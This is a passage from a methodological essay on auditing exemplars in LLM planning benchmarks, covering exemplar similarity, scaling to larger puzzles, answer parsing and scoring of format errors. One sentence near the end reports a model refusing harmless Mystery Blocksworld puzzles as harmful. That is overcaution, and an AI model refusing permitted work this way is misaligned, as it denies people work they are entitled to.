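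|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two matching | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| Both swapped | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |
| One swapped | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| All types | 32 | prompt too long | 23.3 | 50 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| New goal place | 30 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
| Shortest plan | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50 | 43.3 |

The revision gives 50.7% for GPT-3.5-Instruct with two matching exemplars and leaves the rest of that model's column unchanged. It also adds a later release of GPT-4, whose score fell from 26.7% to 3.3% when both exemplars came from another type.

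Verma and colleagues conclude that the models succeed by approximately retrieving what the prompt shows them, and that they depend heavily on exemplars that resemble the query. The result in the second row is striking, and it holds for every model they tested this way. Several other results fit that conclusion less well. They write that performance drops significantly when one of the two exemplars is of another type, but GPT-3.5-Turbo did about as well as before and Claude rose from 56.6% to 60%. Claude's rise amounts to two more games out of 60, so it doesn't show that the swap helped, but there is no sign of the predicted drop. GPT-4's score more than doubled when the exemplars stopped demonstrating how to search, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it needed to imitate the search.

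In the synonym test, the researchers seem to have replaced words automatically. The exemplar they print contains the command "oballpointpen refrigerator 1", because replacing "pen" with "ballpointpen" also changed "open". "Potato" likewise became "saucepanato". The exemplar therefore taught a command that the game doesn't have, and many objects in AlfWorld can't be reached without opening a door. GPT-3.5-Turbo's fall to 1.6% may reflect this error at least as much as any trouble with synonyms.

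The study also varied the written thoughts in the exemplars. Replacing all of them with a stock phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step hardly affected the GPT-3.5 models, raised GPT-4 from 23.3% to 36.6%, and lowered Claude from 56.6% to 30%. Deleting the thoughts altogether, a condition called Act and reported in the revision, raised the later GPT-4 from 26.7% to 70%. This suggests that anything useful to the GPT models in the exemplars was mostly in the actions, while Claude seems to have used the thoughts.

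### What the swap does and doesn't prove

When both exemplars come from another type, the prompt loses more than a similar plan. The prompt for the GPT models was one sentence about interacting with a household, then the two exemplars, then the query. It had no list of commands, so the exemplars were the only place where a model could learn how to phrase one. Bhambri and colleagues print the pairings they used:

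| Query | Exemplars when both are swapped | Command the exemplars have no reason to show |
|---|---|---|
| Put | Examine | put |
| Clean | Cool | clean |
| Heat | Put | heat |
| Cool | Put two | cool |
| Examine | Clean | use (for the lamp) |
| Put two | Heat | none |

For five of the six types, the model probably had to guess the wording of the command the chore depends on. The rest of the results fit this explanation fairly well. With one matching exemplar, or one of every type, the prompt contains all the necessary commands, and only GPT-3.5-Instruct's performance fell sharply in these conditions.

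Missing commands can't be the only cause, though. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-Instruct exemplars of putting one object somewhere and asked it to put two. Success fell from 52% to 9%, even though those exemplars show every command the query needs. When they gave it heating exemplars for simple put queries, success fell from 18% to 0%, although heating something in AlfWorld involves picking it up and putting it somewhere. These results are the best evidence for the researchers' interpretation, but they come from a single model released in 2023.

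Even if every command had been in the prompt, the swap would not measure the exemplar effect, because a misleading exemplar is different from no exemplar. Neither version of the study has a zero-shot condition. Act keeps the same two exemplars and removes only their thoughts. A model that wins 56.6% of games with matching exemplars and 6.6% with mismatched ones might win any share without exemplars, including more than 56.6%.

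Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, compared correct and incorrect hints with a baseline that had no hint. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on AlfWorld. It won 91.8% of games without a hint, 99.3% when the prompt named a place where the object really was, and 64.9% when the prompt named a wrong place. It went to the named place first in every game. The correct hint raised the win rate by 7.5 points and the wrong one lowered it by 26.9, so someone who compared only the two hints would have credited the correct hint with a gain of 34 points. Comparing matching with mismatched exemplars, without a no-exemplar baseline, could exaggerate the value of exemplars in the same way.

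The same paper shows how much a matching exemplar could help in AlfWorld. Chen and Chen wrote a simple script that searches for an object in a fixed order of places, based on where objects of that kind usually were in the training games. Once it finds the object, it runs a fixed sequence for that type of chore, such as take, clean, put. The script won all 134 unseen games. An exemplar of the matching type contains the same fixed sequence, and the thoughts in ReAct's exemplars also list the places where an object is likely to be. The model then has very little left to plan, because it only has to go round the room and recognise the object when it appears.

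### Do newer models depend on exemplars this much?

Nobody appears to have repeated the swap on models from 2025 or 2026. The criticised practice continues in *Verify--Backtrack Loop* (2026), which gives its AlfWorld agents one exemplar that matches the query's type of chore.

ReAct still fails often with some newer models, according to recent papers that use it as a baseline. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-235B, a large open model, won 96% of the simplest pick-and-place games with ReAct but 38% of those that involve cooling something. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports overall ReAct success rates of 20.1% for Gemma 4 26B and 14.9% for Qwen3.5-9B, with one attempt at each game and a limit of 30 steps. Neither paper varied the exemplars, so the low scores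 could have other causes.

One of those causes is format. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 have no ReAct score in the graph-informed planning paper because they kept writing actions that the game didn't recognise. Bhambri and colleagues had seen the same problem with GPT-4o, which scored zero in every condition because it explained itself before acting, even though every prompt included two complete games in the right format. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that exemplars will make a model follow the format.

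Similar exemplars may also help newer models less. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, even exemplars retrieved to suit each query seldom beat the zero-shot score. But the paper used reasoning tests such as school mathematics, where a capable model has already learned the methods. Exemplars might help more in a planning domain with unfamiliar rules, and only a test on that domain would show whether they do.

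### An audit checklist

An evaluator can do most of this before running a model:

1. Save several complete prompts exactly as the model receives them and read them through. This is how one finds an "oballpointpen".
2. Find out how the test picks its exemplars. Note whether they are fixed or random, and whether the choice uses the query's type, its solution or feedback from the validator.
3. List the format rules and legal actions that appear only in the exemplars. The prompt will need to state these in words.
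4. For each query, rename the exemplar's objects in every possible way and run the resulting plans through the validator. Report the share of queries that copying could solve.
5. Compute the similarity between the exemplars' plans and the query's plan, using the closest one if the query has several correct plans. Compare the results with those for random pairs from the same generator.
6. Compare plan lengths. If every exemplar and every query needs six actions, the exemplars show the model when to stop.
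7. Look for objects, starting positions and goals that the exemplars share with the queries, including exact duplicates.
8. Mark any exemplar that demonstrates a search strategy or a general method, even if its plan looks nothing like the query's.
9. When swapping exemplars to see what they contribute, list all the legal actions in every version of the prompt, and include a version with no exemplars.

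## Testing whether a demonstrated method carries over to new problems

Even when a prompt's exemplars demonstrate a general method, only an experiment can show whether the model learned it. Suppose the exemplars build towers of two and three blocks, and the model's score on similar towers goes up. If the model learned how to build a tower, it should also do better on towers of ten or twenty blocks, since the method works at any height. If it learned a short template with blanks for the block names, the gain should fade as the towers get taller than those in the exemplars.

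Varying the starting arrangement can serve the same purpose as adding more blocks. The take-apart-and-rebuild method works whether the blocks start in one pile, in several piles or on the table, while a template fits only the arrangement it came from.

### Short exemplars and tall towers

Stechly and colleagues ran this test on Blocksworld in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*. They used five chain-of-thought prompts, each narrower than the one before:

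| Prompt | What it adds to the query | Problems it should help with |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | The phrase "let's think step by step", with no exemplar | Any problem |
| Progression proof | Exemplars that give the state before and after each action and explain why the action is legal | Any problem in PDDL |
| General method | Exemplars that take all the towers apart and then build the goal | Any Blocksworld problem |
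| Stacking | Exemplars that start with every block on the table and build one tower | Problems of that kind, called table-to-stack |
| Alphabetical stacking | The same, but with the letters always in alphabetical order | Table-to-stack problems with alphabetical towers |

A narrower prompt leaves the model less to work out. With the last prompt, the model can succeed by adding the next letter until none are left.

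The researchers first tested each prompt on the problems it was designed for. Only the narrowest prompts helped much, and accuracy fell steeply as the number of blocks grew. But the prompts were tested on different problems, so the general method may have looked weak because its problems were harder. In a second experiment, they tested the prompts on the same 261 table-to-stack instances, with towers of 3 to 20 blocks. The stacking exemplars had only two and three blocks. They left out alphabetical stacking and added two prompts whose exemplars show finished plans without reasoning.

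| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplar | 19.1% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| Step by step, no exemplar | 21.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| Plain exemplars from all of Blocksworld | 13.7% | 16.4% | 6.1% |
| Progression proof | 15.3% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| General method | 37.1% | 37.1% | 51.3% |
| Plain table-to-stack exemplars | 18.0% | 15.7% | 8.8% |
| Stacking | 40.6% | 24.5% | 59.3% |

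GPT-4-Turbo's scores, like those of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, suggest that a general method can help nearly as much as a narrow one. The general method produced about 84% of the stacking prompt's gain for GPT-4-Turbo, a difference of only nine instances, and 86% for GPT-4.

The general method's result is also hard to explain as copying. Both exemplars the paper prints for this method begin by unstacking a block, which is impossible when every block is on the table. A model that copied those plans would fail at the first action, so the models must have skipped the first half of the method and applied the second. However, the longer of these exemplars may have helped with tall towers, because its plan has 12 actions, while plans in the stacking exemplars have at most four.

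The better evidence for the researchers' view is that no prompt stayed accurate as the towers grew. The researchers also sampled five answers per query and kept the most common plan, which often helps on other tasks. Here it lowered GPT-4-Turbo's score with the stacking prompt from 40.6% to 24.5%, and most queries produced five different answers. The demonstrated method gives exactly one plan for a single tower, so a model that followed it reliably would have given the same answer each time.

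### Coins, letters and sums

The same team also tested GPT-4-Turbo on the coin-flip and last-letter tasks, and on an arithmetic task, at varying lengths. The printed coin-flip exemplars involve one to three people. Accuracy was perfect for up to four people and fell below 90% only at 31. This is real generalisation, although the task requires little more than counting the flips.

Results were worse on the other tasks. On last letters, with lists of up to 20 words, exemplars helped with short lists, but on long ones accuracy fell to the level without worked reasoning. The answers still tended to contain the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. Small changes to the rule also cut accuracy by about half, even with reasoning in the exemplars, to 27% on last vowels and 26% when the model had to take the first letter of the first word, the second letter of the second, and so on.

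The third task was to simplify nested arithmetic expressions such as 3/(9−(5+1)), with up to 29 operations. Exemplars raised accuracy from 24% to 50%, while adding "let's think step by step" without exemplars raised it to 56%. The gain from exemplars again shrank as the expressions got longer. To find out why, the researchers tested five models on all 118 one-step problems in which two single-digit numbers give a single-digit result, and every model solved all of them. The researchers inferred that the decline did not come from small errors accumulating, and that the models had failed to learn the procedure from the exemplars.

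### Why a falling score is ambiguous

That inference matters because a model can know a method perfectly well and still fail on long problems. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out the arithmetic. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, then it completes t steps with probability

pᵗ.

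Building a tower of n blocks from the table takes 2(n − 1) actions. A model that always knows what to do next, but sometimes slips, would therefore score as follows:

| Accuracy per action | 3 blocks (4 actions) | 6 blocks (10 actions) | 10 blocks (18 actions) | 20 blocks (38 actions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 83% | 68% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 40% | 14% |
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 15% | 2% |

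The last row looks much like the result of a template that stops working, even though this hypothetical model has learned the method. If the 261 Blocksworld instances were spread evenly across the heights, a model that got each action right a little over 97% of the time would match GPT-4's 59.3%.

Perfect scores on 118 separate sums don't rule out this explanation, because models can be less accurate on a step within a long task than on the same step alone. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, then showed them one word at a time and asked for a running total. The plan was in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. Nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its tasks by the 15th turn.

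Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, and later answers got worse when the researchers put wrong totals into the conversation history. Real scores can therefore fall faster than pᵗ. In the nested sums, a model must also find the right bracket and copy the rest of the expression at each step, which the 118 separate sums don't test. Stechly and colleagues may still be right that GPT-4-Turbo never learned the procedure, but their check doesn't establish it.

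### Easy and hard exemplars in trip planning

In *NATURAL PLAN*, Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2024) tried exemplars that were easier or harder than the query. Their benchmark covers trips, meetings and calendars, and its prompts normally include five solved problems from the same task, partly so that software can read the answers. In trip planning, the model must order 3 to 10 European cities using only direct flights and satisfy constraints such as seeing a friend in Paris between day 3 and day 5. Each problem has one solution, which the answer must match exactly. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest on this task at 34.8%, and all five models scored below 5% with ten cities.

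In the extra test, the five exemplars had either two fewer cities than the query or two more. The easier exemplars generally worked better, although a model that extracts a method should benefit from the harder ones, which demonstrate everything an easier query requires. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash were exceptions and did better with harder exemplars on queries of five to eight cities. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models still have trouble using hard demonstrations.

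This design can't show whether a gain from exemplars shrinks as problems get larger, because the exemplars grow along with the queries. A five-city query comes with three-city exemplars and a ten-city query with eight-city ones, so the query always has two more cities than its exemplars. The experiment also has no zero-shot scores, so readers can't tell how much of the drop at ten cities is due to the exemplars and how much to the problem itself.

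Increasing the number of exemplars from 1 to 800 raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on trip planning from 2.7% to 39.9%, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash peaked at 20 exemplars and then got worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro may have learned more about how to plan a trip, but a larger set is also more likely to contain an exemplar close to the query.

### Exemplars that demonstrate a search

*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) presents the best case that models learn a method from exemplars. Its exemplars show a search, including dead ends and returns to earlier states, and periodically restate the current state so the model doesn't lose track. On Blocksworld, GPT-4 scored 82% with these exemplars and 35% with ordinary chain-of-thought exemplars. On Logistics, the scores were 80% and 14%.

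The searches in these exemplars are mostly random. The researchers take one successful attempt and four failed ones, jump between them at random, and finish with the steps that reach the goal. To test whether this randomness did harm, they compared random searches with human-guided ones on two other puzzles. In the Game of 24, which involves combining four numbers to make 24, the scores were 70% with random searches and 71% with guided ones. On crosswords, they were 54% and 52%. A random search shows no good judgement to imitate, so the model probably benefited from the habit of exploring and keeping track.

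Restating the state is unlikely to be enough by itself. The progression proof in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* gives the whole state after every action, and Claude 3 Opus did worse with it than with no exemplar, though on different problems. Sel and colleagues report only one overall score per domain, so we can't tell from their results whether the gain would last on larger instances.

### When the prompt states the method

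An evaluator can also write the method into the prompt as instructions. If the model still fails on large problems, failing to learn from exemplars can't be the only reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models this way, and the result set off a long dispute.

The study used four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 255 for eight. Every prompt included a solved three-disk puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did well on small stacks, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero as the stacks grew. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved 18% of eight-disk puzzles but failed at nine disks.

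The researchers then added pseudocode for the standard solution, which moves all but the largest disk out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the others back on top of it. Accuracy did not improve, and it collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They found the same in Checker Jumping, where red and blue checkers swap sides along a row. They concluded that reasoning models have trouble following logical steps even when given the steps.

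One objection is that the Tower of Hanoi is so famous that the models already knew the solution, so the pseudocode gave them no new information. Shojaee and colleagues respond by pointing to Checker Jumping, which is less familiar. But their pseudocode for Checker Jumping only describes trying every possible move and backing up when stuck. The model still has to search for the solution itself, so this result provides little evidence about whether it can follow prescribed steps.

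Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, raised three other objections:

- *Output limits.* Long solutions may not fit in the model's answer, and models sometimes cut them short on purpose. This explains little of the collapse. By Lawsen's own corrected estimate, a limit of 64,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models write) leaves room for about 12 disks, and most models failed before nine. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues add that with ten disks the first wrong move usually came at around move 100 of 1,023. Stopping early can't cause a wrong move.
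- *Unsolvable puzzles.* In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. The test included six or more pairs with a boat for three, which is impossible. Lawsen was right about this, and the revised version considers only smaller puzzles. The models' accuracy had mostly collapsed by three pairs, which is solvable in 11 moves.
- *Programs.* When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, in a small number of trials. This is good evidence that they knew the method. It isn't evidence that they could carry it out move by move.

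*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the first two objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so that output length was not a constraint, but it still began to fail at around eight disks. In River Crossing, it easily solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. The number of pairs is evidently a poor measure of the puzzle's difficulty.

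### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Later experiments mostly trace the failures to carrying out the steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each Hanoi move to a separate model call, sampled answers until one led the others by a set margin, and passed the new state to the next call. Their system completed more than a million moves without a mistake, and fairly small models without special reasoning training were enough. A model that fails at eight or nine disks in a single answer may therefore still be able to apply the method. However, the software does some of the work by tracking where every disk is.

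Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, supplied a true step-by-step strategy for Checker Jumping, which the original study had not. Even with one move per call, the models failed on larger boards. Voting often didn't help because, although most moves were almost always right, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few wrong more than half the time, so the vote selected the wrong move. Different models had trouble with different moves. Pushkin and Abbé also had the models write out the next eight moves at points of disagreement, then combined the overlapping predictions. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of attempts with 17 checkers a side, which takes 323 moves.

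The pᵗ formula assumes that a model is equally likely to make an error at every step, and these results show how wrong that assumption can be. Even if the model is following the right method, its score can drop suddenly at a certain problem size because the first hard step appears at that size.

In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that spell out a chain of simple calculations, such as adding the third result to the fifth, so the models didn't have to supply a method themselves. Across 15 open models, average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. Where the models wrote out their work, the most common first error was an arithmetic mistake, but errors such as using the wrong number or skipping a step grew from 22.5% of first errors to 36.3% as the chains got longer. Answers that the scorer couldn't read grew from 28.8% of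 all wrong answers to 43.1%, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from format errors.

Reasoning models can follow a given procedure for many more steps than non-reasoning models. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps in a single answer, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that models failed completely when they had to apply two actions in one turn, and did much better when they could write down the state in between. An evaluator testing a reasoning model may therefore need instances far larger than 20-block towers to see any difference between a method and a template.

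### Running the test

1. Write the demonstrated method as a short program and run it on every query, checking its plans with the plan validator. Drop any query that it doesn't solve. This would have caught the impossible river crossings.
2. Choose a measure of size that adds steps without making each step harder. Tower height in table-to-stack problems is a good one. Start at the size of the exemplars and go to several times that, for instance 3, 5, 8, 12 and 20 blocks.
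3. Add a second set of queries of the same size as the exemplars but with different starting arrangements or several goal towers, if the method covers them.
4. Use at least 100 queries per size. A score near 50% then has a standard error of about 5 points. Spreading 261 instances over 18 heights leaves about 14 for each, with a standard error of about 13 points. Three named blocks can form only six towers, so take the names from a larger set.
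5. Keep the exemplars exactly the same for every query. Run each query with and without them, with the same rules, output instructions and a length limit that leaves ample room for the longest plan.
6. Calculate the exemplar effect separately for each size and plot it against size. Plot both scores as well, since the effect has to be small wherever the zero-shot score is already near 100%.

| Shape of the exemplar effect | Likely meaning | What to check next |
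|---|---|---|
| Stays high at every size | The model learned the method, or the exemplars fixed a format problem | Whether exemplars with finished plans and no reasoning help as much |
| Falls gradually | The model uses the method but makes slips | Whether it succeeds with one action per call |
| Drops to zero just above the exemplars' size | The model learned a template, or the first hard step comes there | Where the first wrong action occurs |
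| Holds for larger queries but not for new arrangements | The model learned a method for one kind of problem only | Whether an exemplar of the new kind restores the gain |
| Low at first, then rises and falls | The model needs no help with small problems and can't finish the largest | The zero-shot score at each size |
| Near zero or negative throughout | The exemplars don't help, or they get in the way | Whether the model does better with the method in words |

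Locating the first wrong action is often the most informative of these checks. If the plans in the stacking exemplars have four actions and the model keeps stopping or going wrong at the fifth, it has probably copied their length. Slips would occur at many different points, and errors caused by a hard step would recur in the same situation even when the evaluator changes the exemplars.

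## Taking the exemplars out without breaking the test

Exemplars in a prompt can show the model how to format its answer. If the evaluator removes them without specifying the format in another way, the model can score lower because of format errors, even if it plans as well as before.

Without an exemplar, a model might answer the three-block problem like this:

```
1. Take C off A and put it on the table.
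2. Move B onto C.
3. Move A onto B.
```

Anyone with three wooden blocks could follow these instructions and reach the goal. But software written to read six lines in the style of "unstack C from A" can't read them, so the answer fails. This may partly explain results like the near-zero zero-shot score on Blocksworld that Valmeekam and colleagues report for Gemini 1 Pro.

Long plans are more exposed to this problem, since one unreadable line spoils the whole answer.

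### A scoring error in mathematics

Cheng and colleagues document the clearest case of this in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They tested open models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school word problems. Each prompt told the model to reason step by step and mark its final answer with the typesetting command `\boxed{}`. But two programs that researchers use for scoring, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, took the last number in the response instead of the boxed one. In one example, the model correctly boxed 6 as a walking speed, but the software recorded 12.

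This error had not shown up with exemplars in the prompt because their solutions ended with "So the answer is" and the boxed number. When a model imitated them, the last number in its output was the answer. Without exemplars, a model could add a closing remark that contained some other number.

When Cheng and colleagues changed the software to read the box, the zero-shot prompt went from scoring below the few-shot prompts to scoring above all of them. The comparison was uneven because they had corrected only the zero-shot scores. Their finding that exemplars seldom help strong models comes from later experiments, in which they corrected every score on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of 5,000 competition problems. In one of those comparisons, a few-shot prompt came out ahead by around 0.2 points.

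They also masked parts of the exemplars on GSM8K to find out which parts mattered, still using the uncorrected software:

- With "xxx" in place of the question, the exemplar still showed a complete worked answer.
- With "xxx" in place of the question and the reasoning, it showed only the closing phrase and the answer.
- With "xxx" in place of everything, it showed nothing useful.

Accuracy fell with each further step of masking, and full masking brought it back to the uncorrected zero-shot level. The closing phrase helped even without any reasoning before it, which is good evidence that the model was learning the layout from the exemplars. The drop when the reasoning was masked is harder to interpret, because the reasoning might have helped the model solve the problem as well as showing it what an answer looks like. In a separate test on three Qwen2.5 models, replacing half of the exemplar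 text with "XXX" or shuffling its words usually did little harm, so these models probably weren't learning much from the reasoning.

Exemplars helped some models with more than the answer format. With corrected scoring, exemplars still significantly raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and of two older ones, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the exemplars supplied intermediate steps that these models struggled to produce themselves. An evaluator who removes exemplars from a test of weak or old models can therefore expect some of the loss in accuracy to remain after fixing the format.

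A model can also get similar scores with and without exemplars while failing on different problems. Llama 3.1 8B scored almost the same on GSM8K with no exemplars as with eight, but it missed only 91 problems under both prompts. It missed another 92 only without exemplars and 91 only with them, so it's worth saving the result for every query as well as the overall score.

All of this evidence comes from mathematics, not planning. A GSM8K answer is a single number, while a plan is a list of actions that must all be readable, so format could matter more in planning. The study can't show how much of any particular planning score is due to format.

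### Rewriting the prompt

The remedy is to put into words what the exemplar showed. Suppose the original prompt, like PlanBench's one-shot prompt, has no output instructions and relies on the exemplar:

```
RULES
(the same Blocksworld rules as in the first sample prompt)

PROBLEM
E is on D. D and F are on the table. The hand is empty.
Goal: D is on E.
PLAN
unstack E from D
put down E
pick up D
stack D on E
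END

PROBLEM
C is on A. A and B are on the table. The hand is empty.
Goal: A is on B and B is on C.
```

The version without the exemplar would be:

```
RULES
(the same rules, word for word)

OUTPUT
You may reason in writing first. Then write a line with the word
PLAN, your actions in order, and a line with the word END.
Put one action on each line, with no numbers or comments.
Use only these forms, replacing X and Y with the letters that name the blocks:
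pick up X
put down X
stack X on Y
unstack X from Y
Write out every action, even if it seems obvious.

PROBLEM
C is on A. A and B are on the table. The hand is empty.
Goal: A is on B and B is on C.
```

The four forms are in alphabetical order, so they don't suggest a sequence for the plan. The last instruction deals with answers like "Move B onto C", which merge two actions into one. The new prompt also explicitly allows the model to reason before giving its plan. The exemplar went straight from the goal to the plan, which might have led a model to reason less.

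If the evaluator tested only the original and zero-shot prompts, a difference in scores could come from removing the exemplar or from adding the new output instructions. A third prompt, with both the exemplar and the new instructions, separates the two effects. Comparing it with the original prompt shows the effect of the instructions, and comparing it with the zero-shot prompt shows the effect of the exemplar.

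The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Copy the rules, the starting state and the goal without changing a character.
2. List everything the exemplar taught about the answer's layout and write it as instructions. Have someone who hasn't seen the exemplar write an answer from the new prompt, and check that the software can read it.
3. Add the same instructions to the prompt that keeps the exemplar.
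4. Read the answers with a parser (software that turns text into a list of actions) that tolerates differences in layout, then pass the plans to a plan validator that tolerates no mistakes.
5. Check a random sample of the failures by hand.
6. Report format errors separately from illegal actions and missed goals.

Step 2 sometimes has to recover more than layout. In NATURAL PLAN's trip-planning task, a day of travel counts as a day in both cities. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the city of departure, which lowered their measured accuracy. A solved trip would reveal the convention, so an evaluator who removes the solved trips has to state it.

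A zero-shot prompt in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) follows much of this procedure. It gives the domain and problem in PDDL, asks for one action per line in a stated format, and provides a fixed reply, NO_PLAN, for reporting that no plan exists. Without a fixed reply, such a report is easy to mistake for a format error. Models sometimes label solvable problems impossible. Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1-preview did this on 11.5% of solvable instances in Randomized Mystery Blocksworld.

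### What the parser may change

A parser should undo differences in layout without altering the plan. These two jobs are easy to confuse:

| What the model writes | What the parser would have to do | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| "2. Put down C." | Remove the number, capital letter and full stop | Yes |
| "(put-down c)" | Convert PDDL to the expected wording | Yes |
| "place C on the table" | Look up "place on the table" in a fixed list of synonyms | Yes, if the list predates the results |
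| "move B onto C" | Add the missing action of lifting B | No |
| "unstack A from C", when C is on A | Swap the blocks | No |
| "pick up D", when there is no D | Choose another block | No |

To expand "Move B onto C", the software needs B's location, because the missing action is *pick up* if B is on the table and *unstack* if B is on another block. Keeping track of where blocks are is part of what the test measures, so it's better to prevent such answers in the prompt and count any that still appear as format errors.

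Some benchmarks are more lenient. *LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) replaces an action in the wrong format with the closest action in the domain by edit distance, the number of single characters that one must add, delete or change. This is a convenient way to fix spelling mistakes, but a rule like this could also turn an impossible action into a correct one, because "stack A on A" is only one character away from "stack A on B".

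The parser also needs a rule for answers that contain more than one plan, because a model that reasons in writing may draft a plan and then replace it with a corrected one. The parser can reasonably take the last complete plan between the PLAN and END lines. Trying every draft and keeping whichever passes would give the model extra attempts.

Mathematics tests have similar rules. For GSM8K, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) looks first for an answer after a special marker, then for a boxed answer, then for the words "the answer is", and takes the last number if all of these fail. This left fewer than 0.1% of answers unreadable. That low rate is only partly reassuring, because the faulty GSM8K software also found a number nearly every time, but the number wasn't always the answer.

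The validator that runs after the parser should be strict. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) describes how the VAL program reports the first action whose preconditions fail, so the evaluator can see where a plan went wrong.

### Counting the failures

A failed answer can contain a format error, an illegal action or a plan that stops short of the goal. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) gives a breakdown close to this for 1,280 planning problems across 21 domains:

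| Model | Solved | Broke a rule | Missed the goal | Other, including format errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 58.6% | 18.0% | 17.9% | 5.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.6% | 28.6% | 44.8% | 6.1% |
| o1-mini | 13.2% | 68.9% | 5.9% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 81.6% | 3.6% | 6.1% |

The last column puts a limit on how much format errors could matter, provided that the software has classified the answers correctly. If every answer in it contained a correct plan, o1-mini's score would rise from 13% to 25%, which is a large change, while o1's would rise only from 59% to 64%. More generally, if v of n answers are correct and f are unreadable, the share of correct plans lies between

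v/n and (v + f)/n.

Researchers disagree about how to score unreadable answers. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a study of small models doing mathematics, lists unreadable answers, wrong answers, and crashes or timeouts separately, but counts them all as incorrect. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes unreadable answers from its accuracy figures. Excluding them gives v/(n − f), which can overstate the accuracy of a model that gives unreadable answers whenever a problem is hard. Counting them as incorrect and reporting f alongside the score seems better.

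Refusals should also have their own category. In tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery Blocksworld prompts on the grounds that responding would be harmful, and these refusals don't measure how well it could have solved them.

The software's count of format errors misses some parsing mistakes. If the parser extracts a draft plan that the model discarded, the validator will report an illegal action, and the mistake will look like bad planning. Someone therefore has to read a sample of all the failures, including those where the software reported no format error.

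Suppose the software passes 240 of 600 answers, and a person checks 60 of the 360 failures at random. If 9 of those 60 contain a correct plan, then an estimated 15% of all the failures, or 54, do too. The corrected score is 294 out of 600, or 49% instead of 40%, with a sampling standard error of about 3 points. The evaluator should also check some of the passes, since a parser can make a bad plan pass. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) uses a more general version of this correction, called prediction-powered inference, which combines automatic marks for all the answers with human marks for a few.

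How much work this deserves depends on the models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), pattern-matching software failed to read 47.4% of answers from a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, but only 3.3% from a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion. Stronger recent models may have less trouble with formatting. *PlanningBench* (2026), a set of scheduling and allocation problems unrelated to PlanBench, attributes only 0.7% to 3.4% of failures to format, depending on the model. But it leaves out blank answers, and its judge is another language model, which can probably read layouts that a parser can't.

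### Templates, masked exemplars and exemplars from other domains

An evaluator who worries that written instructions won't be enough can use a substitute for the exemplar. A format-only template shows how to lay out an answer without including a problem or a solution. A masked exemplar keeps the structure of a solved problem but blanks out its contents. An exemplar from another domain shows a complete solution to a different kind of problem, such as delivering a parcel by truck.

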